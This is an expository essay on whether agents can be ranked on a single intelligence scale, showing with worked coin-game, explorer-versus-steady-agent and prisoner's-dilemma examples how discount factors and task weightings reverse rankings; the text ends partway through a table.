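# Whether intelligence can be ranked on a single scale when the ranking depends on how performance is weighted

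## What a single scale of intelligence would require

People often compare the intelligence of a few agents of the same kind, usually with some purpose in mind. A teacher calls one pupil brighter than another, a dog owner ranks a collie above a pug, and a programmer says this year's AI model is smarter than last year's. A much stronger claim is that every agent, whether human, animal or machine, has a place on one line from less to more intelligent. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call this the linear model of intelligence in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, and they reject it.

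*What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Haas, 2015) quotes a 2015 talk in which Nick Bostrom, the philosopher and author of *Superintelligence*, describes artificial intelligence moving up a single scale. It starts at zero, reaches the level of a mouse after many years of work, then that of a chimpanzee, then that of a "village idiot", and a few moments later passes the physicist Edward Witten. "The train doesn't stop at Humanville Station," Bostrom adds. The idea goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, whose 1965 argument Chalmers (2010) examines in *The Singularity*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one still. Chalmers points out that the argument assumes both that there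 is such a thing as intelligence and that systems can be compared by how much of it they have.

### Agents, environments and rewards

Much of the formal work on the question takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical rewards. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define the terms unusually broadly. An agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. An environment is the situation the agent acts in, and it responds to each action with a new observation and a reward, which in their scheme is a number between 0 and 1. The agent's policy, or strategy, is the rule that uses everything that has happened so far to determine its next action, or a probability for each possible action. Its reward stream is the sequence of rewards it collects over time in one environment. These definitions don't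 depend on how the agent works internally, so both a chess program and a person pressing buttons count as agents.

Rewards replace instructions because an examiner can tell a person what the goal is but cannot tell a dog, and a machine may not understand language either. They serve the same purpose as food in animal training. The environment determines when rewards arrive, so it also fixes the goal, and anyone who chooses an environment for a test chooses what counts as success. One drawback, which Legg and Hutter acknowledge, is that an agent with a low score may have failed either to solve the task or to find out what the task was.

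Their example is a game with two 50-cent coins. In each round, someone tosses both coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether zero, one or two heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins, so the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, "one" is the best guess because exactly one head shows half the time, while zero heads and two heads each show a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased so that each lands heads with probability *p*, two heads show with probability *p*² and exactly one head with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so "two" becomes the best guess when *p* exceeds two thirds.

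Suppose three simple agents play two versions of the game, one with fair coins and one with coins that land heads 80% of the time. Agent Zero always guesses zero heads, Agent One always guesses one, and Agent Two always guesses two. Their average winnings per round, in dollars, follow from the probabilities.

| Agent | Fair coins | Biased coins |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Zero | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Agent One | 0.50 | 0.32 |
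| Agent Two | 0.25 | 0.64 |

### Three things a scale can mean

Agent One does better than Agent Zero in both games. Agent Two does as well as Agent Zero with fair coins and far better with biased ones. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well in every setting the measurer allows and better in at least one, so Agents One and Two both dominate Agent Zero. Dominance does not rank Agents One and Two against each other, because each does better than the other in one game.

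A ranking that leaves some pairs of agents uncompared is a partial order. It is consistent, meaning that if agent A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. A complete order is a consistent ranking that compares every pair, allowing ties.

Two agents that dominance does not rank are not tied, because even a small improvement to one of them would break a tie. If Agent One won a cent more per round in each game, 0.51 and 0.33, the improved version would dominate the original. Had the original tied with Agent Two, the improved version would have to rank above Agent Two as well. But Agent Two still wins the biased game by a wide margin, so dominance still does not rank the two. Unranked agents can stay unranked through many such improvements to one of them.

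Good's ultraintelligent machine surpasses every human in all intellectual activities, so it dominates every human, and a partial order is enough to rank it above them. The definition of superintelligence that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote from Bostrom's book is slightly weaker, because it requires greatly exceeding human performance only in "virtually all domains of interest". If humans still do better in even one domain, the machine does not dominate them, and a person who cared mostly about that domain could still rank the humans first. Ranking such a machine above humanity therefore requires judging that the exceptions count for little.

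The linear picture needs at least a complete order, which is easy to get because any rule that gives each agent a single number will rank every pair. The plain average of the two coin games gives 0.145 for Agent Zero, 0.41 for Agent One and 0.445 for Agent Two, so it ranks the last two, which were previously unranked relative to each other. That ranking comes from the decision to count the games equally, not from new information about the agents.

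Some uses of the picture need only an order. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, and draws intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes of a graph. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. His thesis requires levels of intelligence, but it doesn't depend on how far apart they are. The 2015 talk does depend on distance, because it claims that the gap between the village idiot and Witten, which looks enormous to us, is small compared with the gap from mouse to chimpanzee to human. That claim can be true or false only if differences on the scale have a size.

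The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* traces the standard vocabulary for types of measurement scale to the psychophysicist S. S. Stevens. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness runs from 1 to 10 and conveys only order, so the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. Degrees Celsius also convey differences, but an object at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero point is arbitrary. Kelvin has a true zero, so it conveys ratios too. Stevens distinguished these types by which changes to the numbers lose no information. On a scale that conveys only order, any transformation that preserves the order loses none. Here, a numerical scale of intelligence means one on which the sizes of differences are meaningful, as in Celsius but not Mohs.

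Chalmers's definition of superintelligence depends on the spacing of the scale as well as the order. He defines it as a level at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. If the mouse scores 1, the human 100 and a machine 1,000, the machine qualifies, because it is 900 points ahead of the human and the human is 99 ahead of the mouse. Replacing each score with its base-10 logarithm keeps the order but changes the scores to 0, 2 and 3. The machine is then only 1 point ahead of the human, who is 2 ahead of the mouse, so it no longer qualifies. Chalmers accepts that some rescaling of this sort can almost always defeat the argument for an intelligence explosion, and answers that only measures that reasonably match intuition should count. That restriction is sensible, but it makes the spacing depend on intuition, and people have the least practice judging intelligence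 at the levels these machines would reach.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless agents fall into a linear order. A linear order alone would not be enough, because taking logarithms of the scores preserves the order but turns an exponential curve into a straight line.

### When a ranking belongs to the agents

Changing the weights on tasks can change which agent ranks higher, whereas switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the readings but never which of two objects is hotter. With equal weights, Agent Two leads Agent One by 0.445 to 0.41. When the weight on the fair game rises to three quarters, Agent One leads by 0.455 to about 0.35, although neither agent has changed its strategy. The weight is an evaluation parameter, chosen by whoever does the measuring. A change in order caused only by such a choice is a rank reversal.

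A ranking depends on the agents alone only if it stays the same under reasonable changes to the evaluation parameters. Otherwise, it also depends on the measurer's choices.

Economists have studied a precise version of this problem for measures that add up several weighted scores, such as university rankings and the older form of the Human Development Index, which gave equal weight to a country's health, education and standard of living. *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2012) calls a comparison between two options robust if no weighting in a given set of allowed weightings reverses it. When the set contains every possible weighting, the comparison is robust exactly when the higher-ranked option scores at least as high on every dimension. If none of its scores is lower, no weighted average of them can be lower either. Conversely, a comparison that holds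 under every weighting must hold when all the weight is on a single dimension, so the higher-ranked option must score at least as high on each one.

Dominance therefore requires no agreement about weights. It also requires no numerical scale, because stretching or squeezing the scores on one dimension never changes which of two scores is higher. In the coin games, Agents One and Two rank above Agent Zero under any weights, except that Two and Zero tie when only the fair game counts. Agents One and Two swap places when the biased game's share of the weight crosses about 44%.

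Requiring agreement across every weighting is a strict test, and Foster and colleagues also consider weaker ones. Someone fairly confident in equal weights might allow only weightings close to equal. The method mixes the original weighting with an arbitrary one and measures how large the arbitrary one's share can be before the order could reverse. For Agent Two's lead over Agent One, that share is only about 12%. When Foster and colleagues applied their method to the Human Development Index, a significant proportion of country comparisons held under every weighting, but many of those among the top ten countries were not very robust. So a partial order can settle many comparisons and still leave open the ones people argue about most.

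Whether a ranking passes then depends on which changes in weighting count as reasonable. Every ranking passes if only one weighting is allowed, and almost none does if every conceivable environment is allowed. If two agents have fixed, different strategies, they act differently at some point in some history. One can construct an environment that leads both agents to that point and rewards only what the first does there, and another that rewards only what the second does. So neither agent dominates the other, even if one of them is very foolish.

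Legg and Hutter describe a game of roughly this kind. A questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. "Yes" wins the note, except in the thirteenth round, when it gets the player shot. A player too dim to have noticed the pattern may say "No" then and live. Hardly anyone would take this as evidence that the dim player was smarter, which is a good reason to leave such games out of an assessment or give them very little weight. But the measurer is again making a choice, and must justify it without already assuming which agent is more intelligent.

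A ranking that fails the test may still be good for a particular purpose. If the only game being played uses the biased coins, Agent Two is the better player, and saying so is not arbitrary as long as the statement specifies the game.

Comparisons of intelligence depend mostly on three evaluation parameters: the weighting of early against late rewards, the choice of environments, and the rule for combining results from different environments. Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition leaves all three parameters open, while their formal measure specifies each one. As we saw with the two coin games, the weight given to each environment can affect the ranking.

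Once an agent can learn, its ranking can also depend on how much early rounds count. Legg and Hutter mention a player that counts the heads and changes its guess if the coins seem biased. Suppose this player starts by guessing one. In the long run it will earn close to 0.50 with fair coins and close to 0.64 with biased ones, so if only the long run counts, it dominates all three simple agents. If early rounds count as well, it trails Agent Two in the biased game, because Agent Two has, by luck, made the best guess since the first toss. The learner is still ahead with fair coins, so the two again have no ranking.

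Changing how results are combined can reverse a ranking even when the games and their weights stay fixed. An average favours Agent Two, as above. Someone who needs a player that never does badly might instead score each agent by the worse of its two results, which puts Agent One ahead by 0.32 to 0.25.

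## How weighting early against late rewards reverses a ranking

Changing how much early rewards count relative to late ones can reverse the ranking of two agents within a single environment, even when the measurer knows every reward both agents will ever receive. Legg and Hutter show this with two imaginary agents. The first, called the steady agent here, quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle (one round of observation, reward and action). The second, the explorer, spends 80 cycles trying different actions and averages only 0.2 per cycle, but after that it can earn 1.0 in every cycle.

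### Where the two agents tie

After 100 cycles the steady agent has collected 90 and the explorer has collected 36, with 16 from its 80 cycles of exploration and 20 from the 20 cycles since. After 1,000 cycles the steady agent has 900 and the explorer has 16 + 920 = 936, so the explorer is now ahead.

The two agents tie when 0.9*n* = 16 + (*n* − 80), where *n* is the number of cycles, which gives *n* = 640. An examiner who stops the test before cycle 640 ranks the steady agent higher, and one who stops it later ranks the explorer higher.

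The steady agent outscores the explorer by 0.7 in each cycle of exploration and trails it by 0.1 in each cycle afterwards. It takes seven later cycles to offset each exploratory one, so the agents tie when exploration makes up one eighth of the test. The same fraction applies however time is weighted. If a share *w* of the total weight falls on the first 80 cycles, the steady agent's average lead is 0.7*w* − 0.1(1 − *w*), which is positive exactly when *w* is more than one eighth. Two examiners can therefore use quite different weightings and still rank these agents the same way, as long as both values of *w* are above one eighth or both are below it.

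A test of fixed length is one such weighting. In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter (2006) gives every cycle up to the last a weight of 1 and every later cycle a weight of 0. He points out that the length is often unknown in advance, because how long people run a system may depend on how well it seems to be doing. Someone who gave up on the explorer at cycle 50 would not find out what it was about to learn. This weighting also ignores whether rewards came early or late within the test.

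### Discounting

The usual alternative is geometric discounting, which multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. A reward *t* steps away therefore has a weight of γ to the power *t*. In an example from Legg and Hutter, with γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and just over 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away.

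Discounting is like playing a game that continues after each cycle with probability γ and otherwise ends. The agent has a probability of γ^*t* of still being in the game to collect a reward *t* steps away, so its discounted sum is the total reward it can expect to collect. The game lasts 1/(1 − γ) cycles on average. This number is the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead still matter.

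When γ is close to 1, about 63% of the weight falls within the horizon of 1/(1 − γ) cycles, and the rest lies beyond it. Hutter also uses a stricter measure, the number of cycles that contain half the weight, which is about ln 2 / ln(1/γ). For γ = 0.95, the first measure gives 20 cycles and the second gives about 14.

To compare the two agents, it helps to put discounted sums on the same scale as the rewards. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying the sum by 1 − γ turns it into a weighted average. The steady agent's average is 0.9 whatever the discount factor. For the explorer, the first 80 cycles carry this share of the weight:

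(1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^79) = 1 − γ^80

All later cycles together carry the remaining γ^80. The explorer's normalised value is therefore

0.2(1 − γ^80) + 1.0 × γ^80 = 0.2 + 0.8γ^80.

This equals 0.9 when γ^80 = 0.875, so exploration again carries one eighth of the weight. That gives γ ≈ 0.9983, an effective horizon of about 600 cycles.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Weight on first 80 cycles | Steady agent | Explorer |
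|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 cycles | 98% | 0.900 | 0.213 |
| 0.99 | 100 cycles | 55% | 0.900 | 0.558 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 cycles | 8% | 0.900 | 0.938 |

Even with a discount factor of 0.99, more than half the weight falls on the explorer's training period. Raising the factor by only 0.009, to 0.999, makes the horizon ten times as long and changes the winner.

Even with a large γ, an agent that explores for long enough can rank below the steady agent. At γ = 0.999 the explorer wins with 80 cycles of exploration, but it would lose if it needed 134. Hutter points out that for every effective horizon, some task needs a longer one. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too little for chess. He also cites a result about choosing repeatedly among slot machines with unknown odds. For any fixed γ below 1, a player with the highest possible expected discounted reward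 can still get stuck on an inferior machine and never learn which is best, because finding the better machine would lose more reward now than it would gain within the horizon.

Legg and Hutter say that which of their two agents is better depends on how we value the near future against the distant future. The discount factor γ can be read as part of the scoring rule or as part of the goal. Legg and Hutter describe it as controlling how greedy or farsighted an agent *should* be, which fits the second reading. On that reading, γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.999 set two different tasks, so it is unsurprising that different agents do well at them. On either reading, someone has to choose γ before either agent gets a score. Legg and Hutter complain that discounting merely expresses the problem as a free parameter, and they go on to look for a definition without one.

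### Reversing more than once

Putting more weight on late rewards always favours the explorer over the steady agent, so their ranking reverses only once. Some other pairs of agents swap places twice as that weight increases.

Suppose one agent earns $1 at once and $2.50 two steps later, while another earns a single reward of $3.25 one step from now. Subtracting the second stream from the first gives differences of (1, −3.25, 2.5), and the first agent's lead in discounted value is

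1 − 3.25γ + 2.5γ² = 2.5(γ − 0.5)(γ − 0.8).

This is positive when γ is below 0.5, negative between 0.5 and 0.8, and positive again above 0.8. At γ = 0.4 the first agent leads by $1.40 to $1.30. At 0.6 it trails by $1.90 to $1.95, and at 0.9 it is back in front by about $3.03 to $2.93. (Dividing every reward by five would bring them all between 0 and 1 and leave the order alone.)

A very impatient measurer gives little weight to anything except the dollar available immediately, and so favors the agent that takes it. A very patient measurer favors the same agent because its total is higher, $3.50 against $3.25. A measurer between these extremes can favor the other agent, because its large reward is only one step away and still counts for a lot, while the first agent's $2.50 is far enough away to lose much of its value. So neither agent is simply the farsighted one, and measurers at opposite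 extremes can agree with each other but disagree with one in the middle.

Economists call this pattern reswitching. In *A Summing Up*, Samuelson (1966) discussed why it can occur, and *A Financial Analysis of Reswitching* sets out his example, which compares two techniques for making champagne. Technique A uses 7 units of labour two periods before the champagne is ready. Technique B uses 2 units three periods before and 6 units one period before. If the producer pays interest at rate *r* on labour from when it is used, A costs 7(1 + *r*)² and B costs 2(1 + *r*)³ + 6(1 + *r*). A is cheaper at interest rates below 50%, B is cheaper between 50% and 100%, and A is cheaper again above 100%.

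An article in Mises Daily explains that B costs more at very high interest rates because the interest on its two early units of labour outweighs everything else, and at very low rates because it needs eight units of labour in all while A needs only seven. The article concludes that one cannot in general rank production processes by their "roundaboutness", meaning roughly how long they tie up resources. Roundaboutness had looked like a property of the technique itself, much as intelligence looks like a property of the agent.

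### How many reversals are possible

Descartes' rule of signs limits how many times the ranking of two agents can reverse as γ varies. The number of positive values of γ at which their discounted sums are equal is at most the number of times the difference between their rewards changes sign over time, ignoring zeros. If it is smaller, it is smaller by an even number. (A value at which the difference between the sums touches zero without crossing it counts at least twice.) Only values of γ below 1 matter for discounting, so the ranking can reverse no more often than the agents swap the lead in reward per cycle.

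Suppose one agent earns more than another up to some cycle *k* and less afterwards. Dividing its discounted lead by γ^*k* doesn't change the lead's sign. After the division, raising γ shrinks the positive contributions from cycles before *k* and enlarges the negative contributions from cycles after it. The divided lead therefore falls as γ rises, so it can cross zero at most once.

When there are several sign changes, the proof removes them one at a time. Let *s* be a point between two cycles where the sign changes. Dividing by γ^*s* and taking the slope of the resulting curve multiplies the difference at cycle *t* by *t* − *s*, which is negative before *s* and positive after. This flips all the earlier signs and keeps the later ones, so the change at *s* disappears and the others remain. A smooth curve must level off somewhere between any two of its zeros, so it has at most one more zero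 than its slope has. Repeating the step until no sign changes are left gives the bound.

The steady agent leads by 0.7 per cycle for 80 cycles and then trails by 0.1 per cycle forever. Its lead changes sign once, so the ranking reverses only once, at γ = 0.9983. The stream is infinite, but multiplying the discounted lead by 1 − γ gives 0.7 − 0.8γ^80, which also has one sign change. The differences (1, −3.25, 2.5) change sign twice, so there must be either two ties or none, and here there are two.

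Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) prove in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs via the Blackwell Discount Factor* that a ranking can reverse arbitrarily many times as the discount factor γ changes, which the bound alone does not show. Given any even number of discount factors between 0 and 1, they construct an environment with just two strategies whose order reverses at exactly those values. One strategy earns 1 immediately and nothing more. The other earns a series of rewards whose discounted value is a polynomial in γ. The rewards set the polynomial's coefficients, so they can be chosen to make it equal 1 at each of the given discount factors.

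Grand-Clément and Petrik illustrate repeated reversals with an example in which the ranking changes at γ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Solving for the second strategy's rewards gives approximately 0.9, 1.04, −3.65, 5.21 and −2.60. Although these rewards vary widely, neither strategy is ever ahead by more than 0.005 between γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.8, so the two are close to a tie over most of the range where they trade places. The reversal between the steady agent and the explorer involves a much larger gap, nearly 0.7 at γ = 0.95.

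Counting sign changes does not limit the number of ranking reversals when the lead keeps changing forever. The number is still finite, however, if the environment has finitely many states and each strategy depends only on the current state. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that each strategy's discounted value is then a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor, so two strategies whose values differ at some discount factor can tie at only finitely many others. Above the largest of these, the ranking stays the same as the discount factor approaches 1.

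That last reversal may come only at a discount factor very close to 1. In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) study the discount factor above which the set of best strategies stops changing. They report earlier constructions, with some randomness in the transitions, in which the effective horizon at this threshold grows like 2^(*n*/3), where *n* is the number of states, so adding three states roughly doubles it. In such environments, a measurer who tried ever larger discount factors and saw no change for a long time still could not be sure that the ranking had settled.

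### Pairs that no discount factor reverses

For many pairs, the ranking never reverses. In *Ranking investment projects*, Foster and Mitra (2003) ask when one project is worth more than another at every discount factor between 0 and 1. Their projects are streams of costs and returns, so the results apply directly to streams of rewards.

An agent that wins at every discount factor γ must have a first reward at least as high as its rival's, because the first reward is nearly all that counts when γ is close to 0. Its total must also be at least as high, because the ranking depends on the total as γ approaches 1. These two conditions are not enough. The agent with $1 and $2.50 has the higher first reward and the higher total, but it still loses when γ is between 0.5 and 0.8.

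One project ranks above another at every discount factor if its running total is never behind the other's and is ahead at least once. This is because the discounted value is the expected running total when the game, which might stop at any time, ends. Foster and Mitra compare the streams (−2, 2, 3, 4, 3) and (−6, 3, 4, 6, 2). The second has the higher return in three of the five periods, but the running totals are −2, 0, 3, 7, 10 for the first and −6, −3, 1, 7, 9 for the second. The first therefore ranks higher at every discount factor.

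Some projects rank higher at every discount factor without meeting this condition. One project costs $10 million and returns $5 million after a year and $8 million after two. Another costs $12 million and returns $10 million and then $3 million. The differences, in millions, are (2, −5, 5), so the first project's running total is $3 million behind after one year. But its discounted lead, 2 − 5γ + 5γ², never drops below $0.75 million. The differences change sign twice, as in the example with two reversals, but here the ranking never reverses.

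Foster and Mitra's partial order does not rank any pair whose order reverses as the discount factor changes. But people who disagree about the exact discount factor can often agree on a range, and they can rank more pairs if the range is narrower. In one of Foster and Mitra's examples, a project that costs 6 and returns 8 beats one that costs 2 and returns 3 only when γ is above 0.8. If everyone accepts that the annual discount rate lies between 1% and 25%, which puts γ between about 0.80 and 0.99, they will all rank the larger project higher. Similarly, people who all insist on an effective horizon of more than 600 cycles will rank the explorer above the steady agent, even if they disagree about the exact horizon.

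Allowing more kinds of weighting has the opposite effect. Geometric discounting requires the same factor in every period. Foster and Mitra find that if the factor may vary between periods, the condition on running totals becomes necessary as well as sufficient for one stream to dominate another. The $10 million project then loses its guaranteed lead, because weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 on the three periods put it $2 million behind.

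### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

So far the reward streams have been fixed numbers, but in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player's rewards depend on how the other player responds. Researchers now also have language models play this game. In each round, two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0.

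One well-known strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A constant defector defects in every round. In agent-environment terms, each strategy is an agent and its opponent is the environment.

Suppose first that the opponent plays tit-for-tat. A constant defector earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, because the opponent retaliates. Its discounted average per round is 5(1 − γ) + γ = 5 − 4γ. Tit-for-tat against itself always cooperates and earns 3 per round. Since 5 − 4γ is greater than 3 when γ is below 0.5, the defector does better below that value and tit-for-tat does better above it. A γ of 0.5 corresponds to an effective horizon of two rounds.

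A third strategy, the alternator, defects in the first round, cooperates in the second, and keeps alternating. Tit-for-tat copies each move one round later, so the alternator earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, a discounted average of 5/(1 + γ). It earns more than the constant defector when γ exceeds 0.25, and more than tit-for-tat's 3 when γ is below two thirds. The three strategies therefore have four different rankings against the same opponent, depending on γ.

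| Discount factor | Highest score | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 0.25 | Constant defector | Alternator | Tit-for-tat |
| Between 0.25 and 0.5 | Alternator | Constant defector | Tit-for-tat |
| Between 0.5 and 0.67 | Alternator | Tit-for-tat | Constant defector |
| Above 0.67 | Tit-for-tat | Alternator | Constant defector |

Against an opponent that always defects, a constant defector earns 1 per round. Tit-for-tat earns 0 in the first round, when it cooperates and the opponent doesn't, and 1 in every later round, for a discounted average of γ. It is therefore behind by 1 − γ whenever the discount factor γ is below 1. A higher discount factor shrinks the gap but never reverses the ranking, because tit-for-tat has no later gain to make up for its first-round loss.

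In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981), the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the evolutionary biologist William Hamilton treated the discount factor γ as the probability that the same two players meet again. They pointed out that when γ is high enough, no strategy is best against every opponent. The best first move depends on the opponent. Against a player who always defects, the best strategy defects at once, since cooperating gains nothing then or later. Suppose instead that the opponent cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects for ever. Defecting at once now averages at most 5 − 4γ, while always cooperating averages 3, so when γ is above 0.5 the best strategy opens by cooperating. No single strategy can be best against both opponents, because a player must choose its first move before seeing which one it faces.

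## Attempts to remove the time parameter

Legg and Hutter, among others, have suggested several ways to avoid choosing a value of γ. Each proposal can be tested on the steady agent, which earns 0.9 in every cycle, and the explorer, which averages 0.2 for 80 cycles and then earns 1.0.

### Weights that fall with the square of time

One candidate, which Legg and Hutter consider more promising than geometric discounting, gives the reward in cycle *i* a weight of 1/*i*². The weights add up to π²/6, or about 1.645, so the first cycle carries 61% of the total. The first 80 cycles carry more than 99%, and the explorer scores about 0.21 against the steady agent's 0.9. Even if the explorer needed only one cycle of exploration, it would score about 0.51 and still lose.

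This rule is attractive because nobody has to pick a time scale. Hutter also works with the nearly identical weights 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), which are easier to add up. They total exactly 1, and those from cycle *k* onwards total 1/*k*. Half of the weight remaining at cycle *k* therefore falls within the next *k* cycles, so an agent's horizon is always about equal to its age. Hutter remarks that people seem to behave similarly, since someone aged *k* usually plans no more than about *k* years ahead.

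The rule has no γ in it, but it is equivalent to a particular opinion about γ. Normalised geometric weights are (1 − γ)γ^(*i* − 1), and averaging them over all discount factors between 0 and 1, counted equally, gives

∫₀¹ (1 − γ)γ^(*i* − 1) dγ = 1/*i* − 1/(*i* + 1) = 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)).

Hutter's weights are thus the average of the weights given by discount factors spread evenly from 0 to 1. Half of these discount factors have an effective horizon of less than two cycles. Only about one in 600 is above 0.9983, where the explorer wins. Unsurprisingly, the average favors the steady agent, but it could favor the explorer if more of the discount factors were close to 1.

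The exponent is also a choice. Any exponent above 1 on 1/*i* gives weights with a finite total, but the explorer wins only if the exponent is below about 1.03. With an exponent that low, half the weight falls after the first tens of billions of cycles, which is a strange way to weight performance.

The ranking also depends on a less obvious choice, which is when to start the clock. If the clock reads *k* when the two agents begin, Hutter's weights give the exploration a share 80/(*k* + 80) of the remaining total weight. This share falls to one eighth at *k* = 560, and the same rule ranks the explorer first if the agents start any later.

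Restarting the clock causes a different problem. Suppose an agent can earn 0.9 at any time and knows that 80 cycles of exploration would raise this to 1.0. Under Hutter's weights, its best plan, by a small margin, is to collect 0.9 for about 1,160 cycles and then explore. The agent will follow this plan if the clock keeps running, but if it restarts the clock every cycle, the exploration is always 1,160 cycles away and never happens.

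Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes a similar trap for someone who discounts play with γ = 0.5 and work with γ = 0.9. When the two values are added, playing today and working ever after is worth 3.20, working from today 3.00, and playing forever 1.00. The person faces the same comparison every day, so they play forever and end up with the worst of the three. Pitis proves that, under standard assumptions about rational choice, no general rule can combine preferences with different discount factors into a single preference that stays consistent over time, unless rewards depend on what happened earlier. Hutter's weights avoid the trap because each cycle keeps its original number, which records how much time has passed.

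### Moving the weights into the environment

Legg and Hutter settled on a simpler condition. They admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, whatever the agent does. An agent's value in such an environment is its expected total reward, with no discounting.

The environment of the steady agent and the explorer does not qualify, because the steady agent's total reward passes 1 in the second cycle. It can qualify if the rewards are shrunk, and Legg and Hutter mention geometric or harmonic discounting as one simple way to do this. Multiplying each reward by its normalised geometric weight at γ = 0.99 gives the steady agent a total of 0.90 and the explorer 0.56. At γ = 0.999 the totals are 0.90 and 0.94. Each value of γ now defines a separate environment that meets the condition, so the choice of γ has become part of the weighting of environments. In a test made up of only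 these two, the explorer comes out ahead if the second has more than about 90% of the weight.

Hernández-Orallo argues more generally, in *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time*, that bounding the total reward builds a discount function into each environment, which is basically the same as drawing one at random from the outputs of a universal computer. In the vast majority of these environments, the first actions matter far more than the rest, yet an agent typically spends them exploring.

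An environment can keep its total reward to at most 1 and still delay that reward, for instance by giving nothing for a thousand cycles and then 1. But Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, point out that postponing much of the reward generally takes a longer program, and Legg and Hutter's measure gives longer programs less weight. An environment that gives 1 after the first action and nothing afterwards also meets the condition, but it would reveal very little about an agent. Averaging the rewards doesn't help either, because an agent with a total of at most 1 averages at most 1/*n* over *n* cycles, which approaches zero for every agent as *n* grows.

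Legg and Hutter expected people to complain that the real universe has no such limit on rewards. They reply that rewards come from a separate goal system, which interprets the state of the universe as good or bad for the agent, and that the limit can belong to this system. This is a fair answer, but it also means that whoever designs the goal system decides how much late success is worth.

### Counting only the long run

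Another approach ranks agents by long-run average reward, the limit of the average over the first *m* cycles as *m* grows, which gives no weight to any particular cycle. The steady agent's long-run average is 0.9. The explorer's average after *m* cycles is 1 − 64/*m*, which approaches 1.0, so the explorer ranks higher.

It would also win if it needed a million cycles to explore, because its average would then be 1 − 800,000/*m*, which has the same limit. The effect of any loss confined to finitely many cycles shrinks to zero as *m* grows. The long-run average therefore gives the same score to an explorer that needs 80 cycles and one that needs a million, although the first does at least as well in every cycle and better in most of the first million. Most people would want a measure of intelligence to give credit for learning faster, which the long-run average does not do.

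Hutter gives a worse example of the long-run average failing to distinguish between strategies. An environment gives a single reward, when the agent first presses a certain button, and a press in cycle *k* earns (*k* − 1)/*k*. An agent that knows when the game ends should press in the last cycle. The later the game ends, the longer the agent should wait, and if the game never ends, it waits forever and gets no reward. Every strategy in this environment has a long-run average of zero, so the criterion does not rank pressing the button above never pressing it.

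Blackwell optimality, named after the statistician David Blackwell, partly solves this problem. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best for every discount factor above some threshold below 1. Such a policy always exists when the environment has finitely many states and actions. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) explains that the discount factors then divide into finitely many intervals, each with its own best policy, and that the Blackwell optimal policy is the one for the interval closest to 1.

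The explorer ranks higher than the steady agent under this criterion. The steady agent's early advantage is at most 0.7 × 80 = 56 at any discount factor, while the explorer's later advantage is 0.1 × γ^80/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. In general, a better long-run average outweighs any finite loss under this criterion.

Finite losses affect the ranking when the long-run averages are equal. An explorer that needs 80 cycles ranks above one that needs 90, because its lead in total reward approaches 8. Allamigeon and colleagues describe the comparison as lexicographic. The long-run average comes first, then any finite difference in total reward, and finer differences in timing break the remaining ties.

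*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies Blackwell optimality to AI models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Among the policies with the highest success rate, this criterion selects the one with the shortest responses on average. By this standard, a model that is right 90% of the time with 1,000-word answers beats one that is right 89% of the time with 100-word answers, though many users would choose the second.

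The criterion can also depend on rewards very far in the future. Allamigeon and colleagues construct an environment with *n* states, and transitions no more complicated than a fair coin toss, in which the threshold corresponds to an effective horizon of at least 2^(*n* − 1) cycles, which is more than a billion for 31 states.

Blackwell optimality also identifies only the best policy and doesn't rank the others. One extension compares any two agents at discount factors close to 1. This ranks every pair in a finite environment if each agent chooses its actions based only on the current state, because the order of two such agents eventually stops reversing as the discount factor approaches 1. The comparison can fail for more general reward streams.

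In one of Hutter's examples, an agent earns 1 for one cycle, 0 for two, 1 for four, 0 for eight, and so on. Its average reward keeps moving between about one third and two thirds. Its discounted average is 1 − γ + γ³ − γ⁷ + …, which can be compared with that of a rival that always earns 0.5.

| Effective horizon | Agent with doubling runs | Constant rival |
|---|---|---|
| 200 cycles | 0.503 | 0.500 |
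| 400 cycles | 0.498 | 0.500 |
| 800 cycles | 0.503 | 0.500 |
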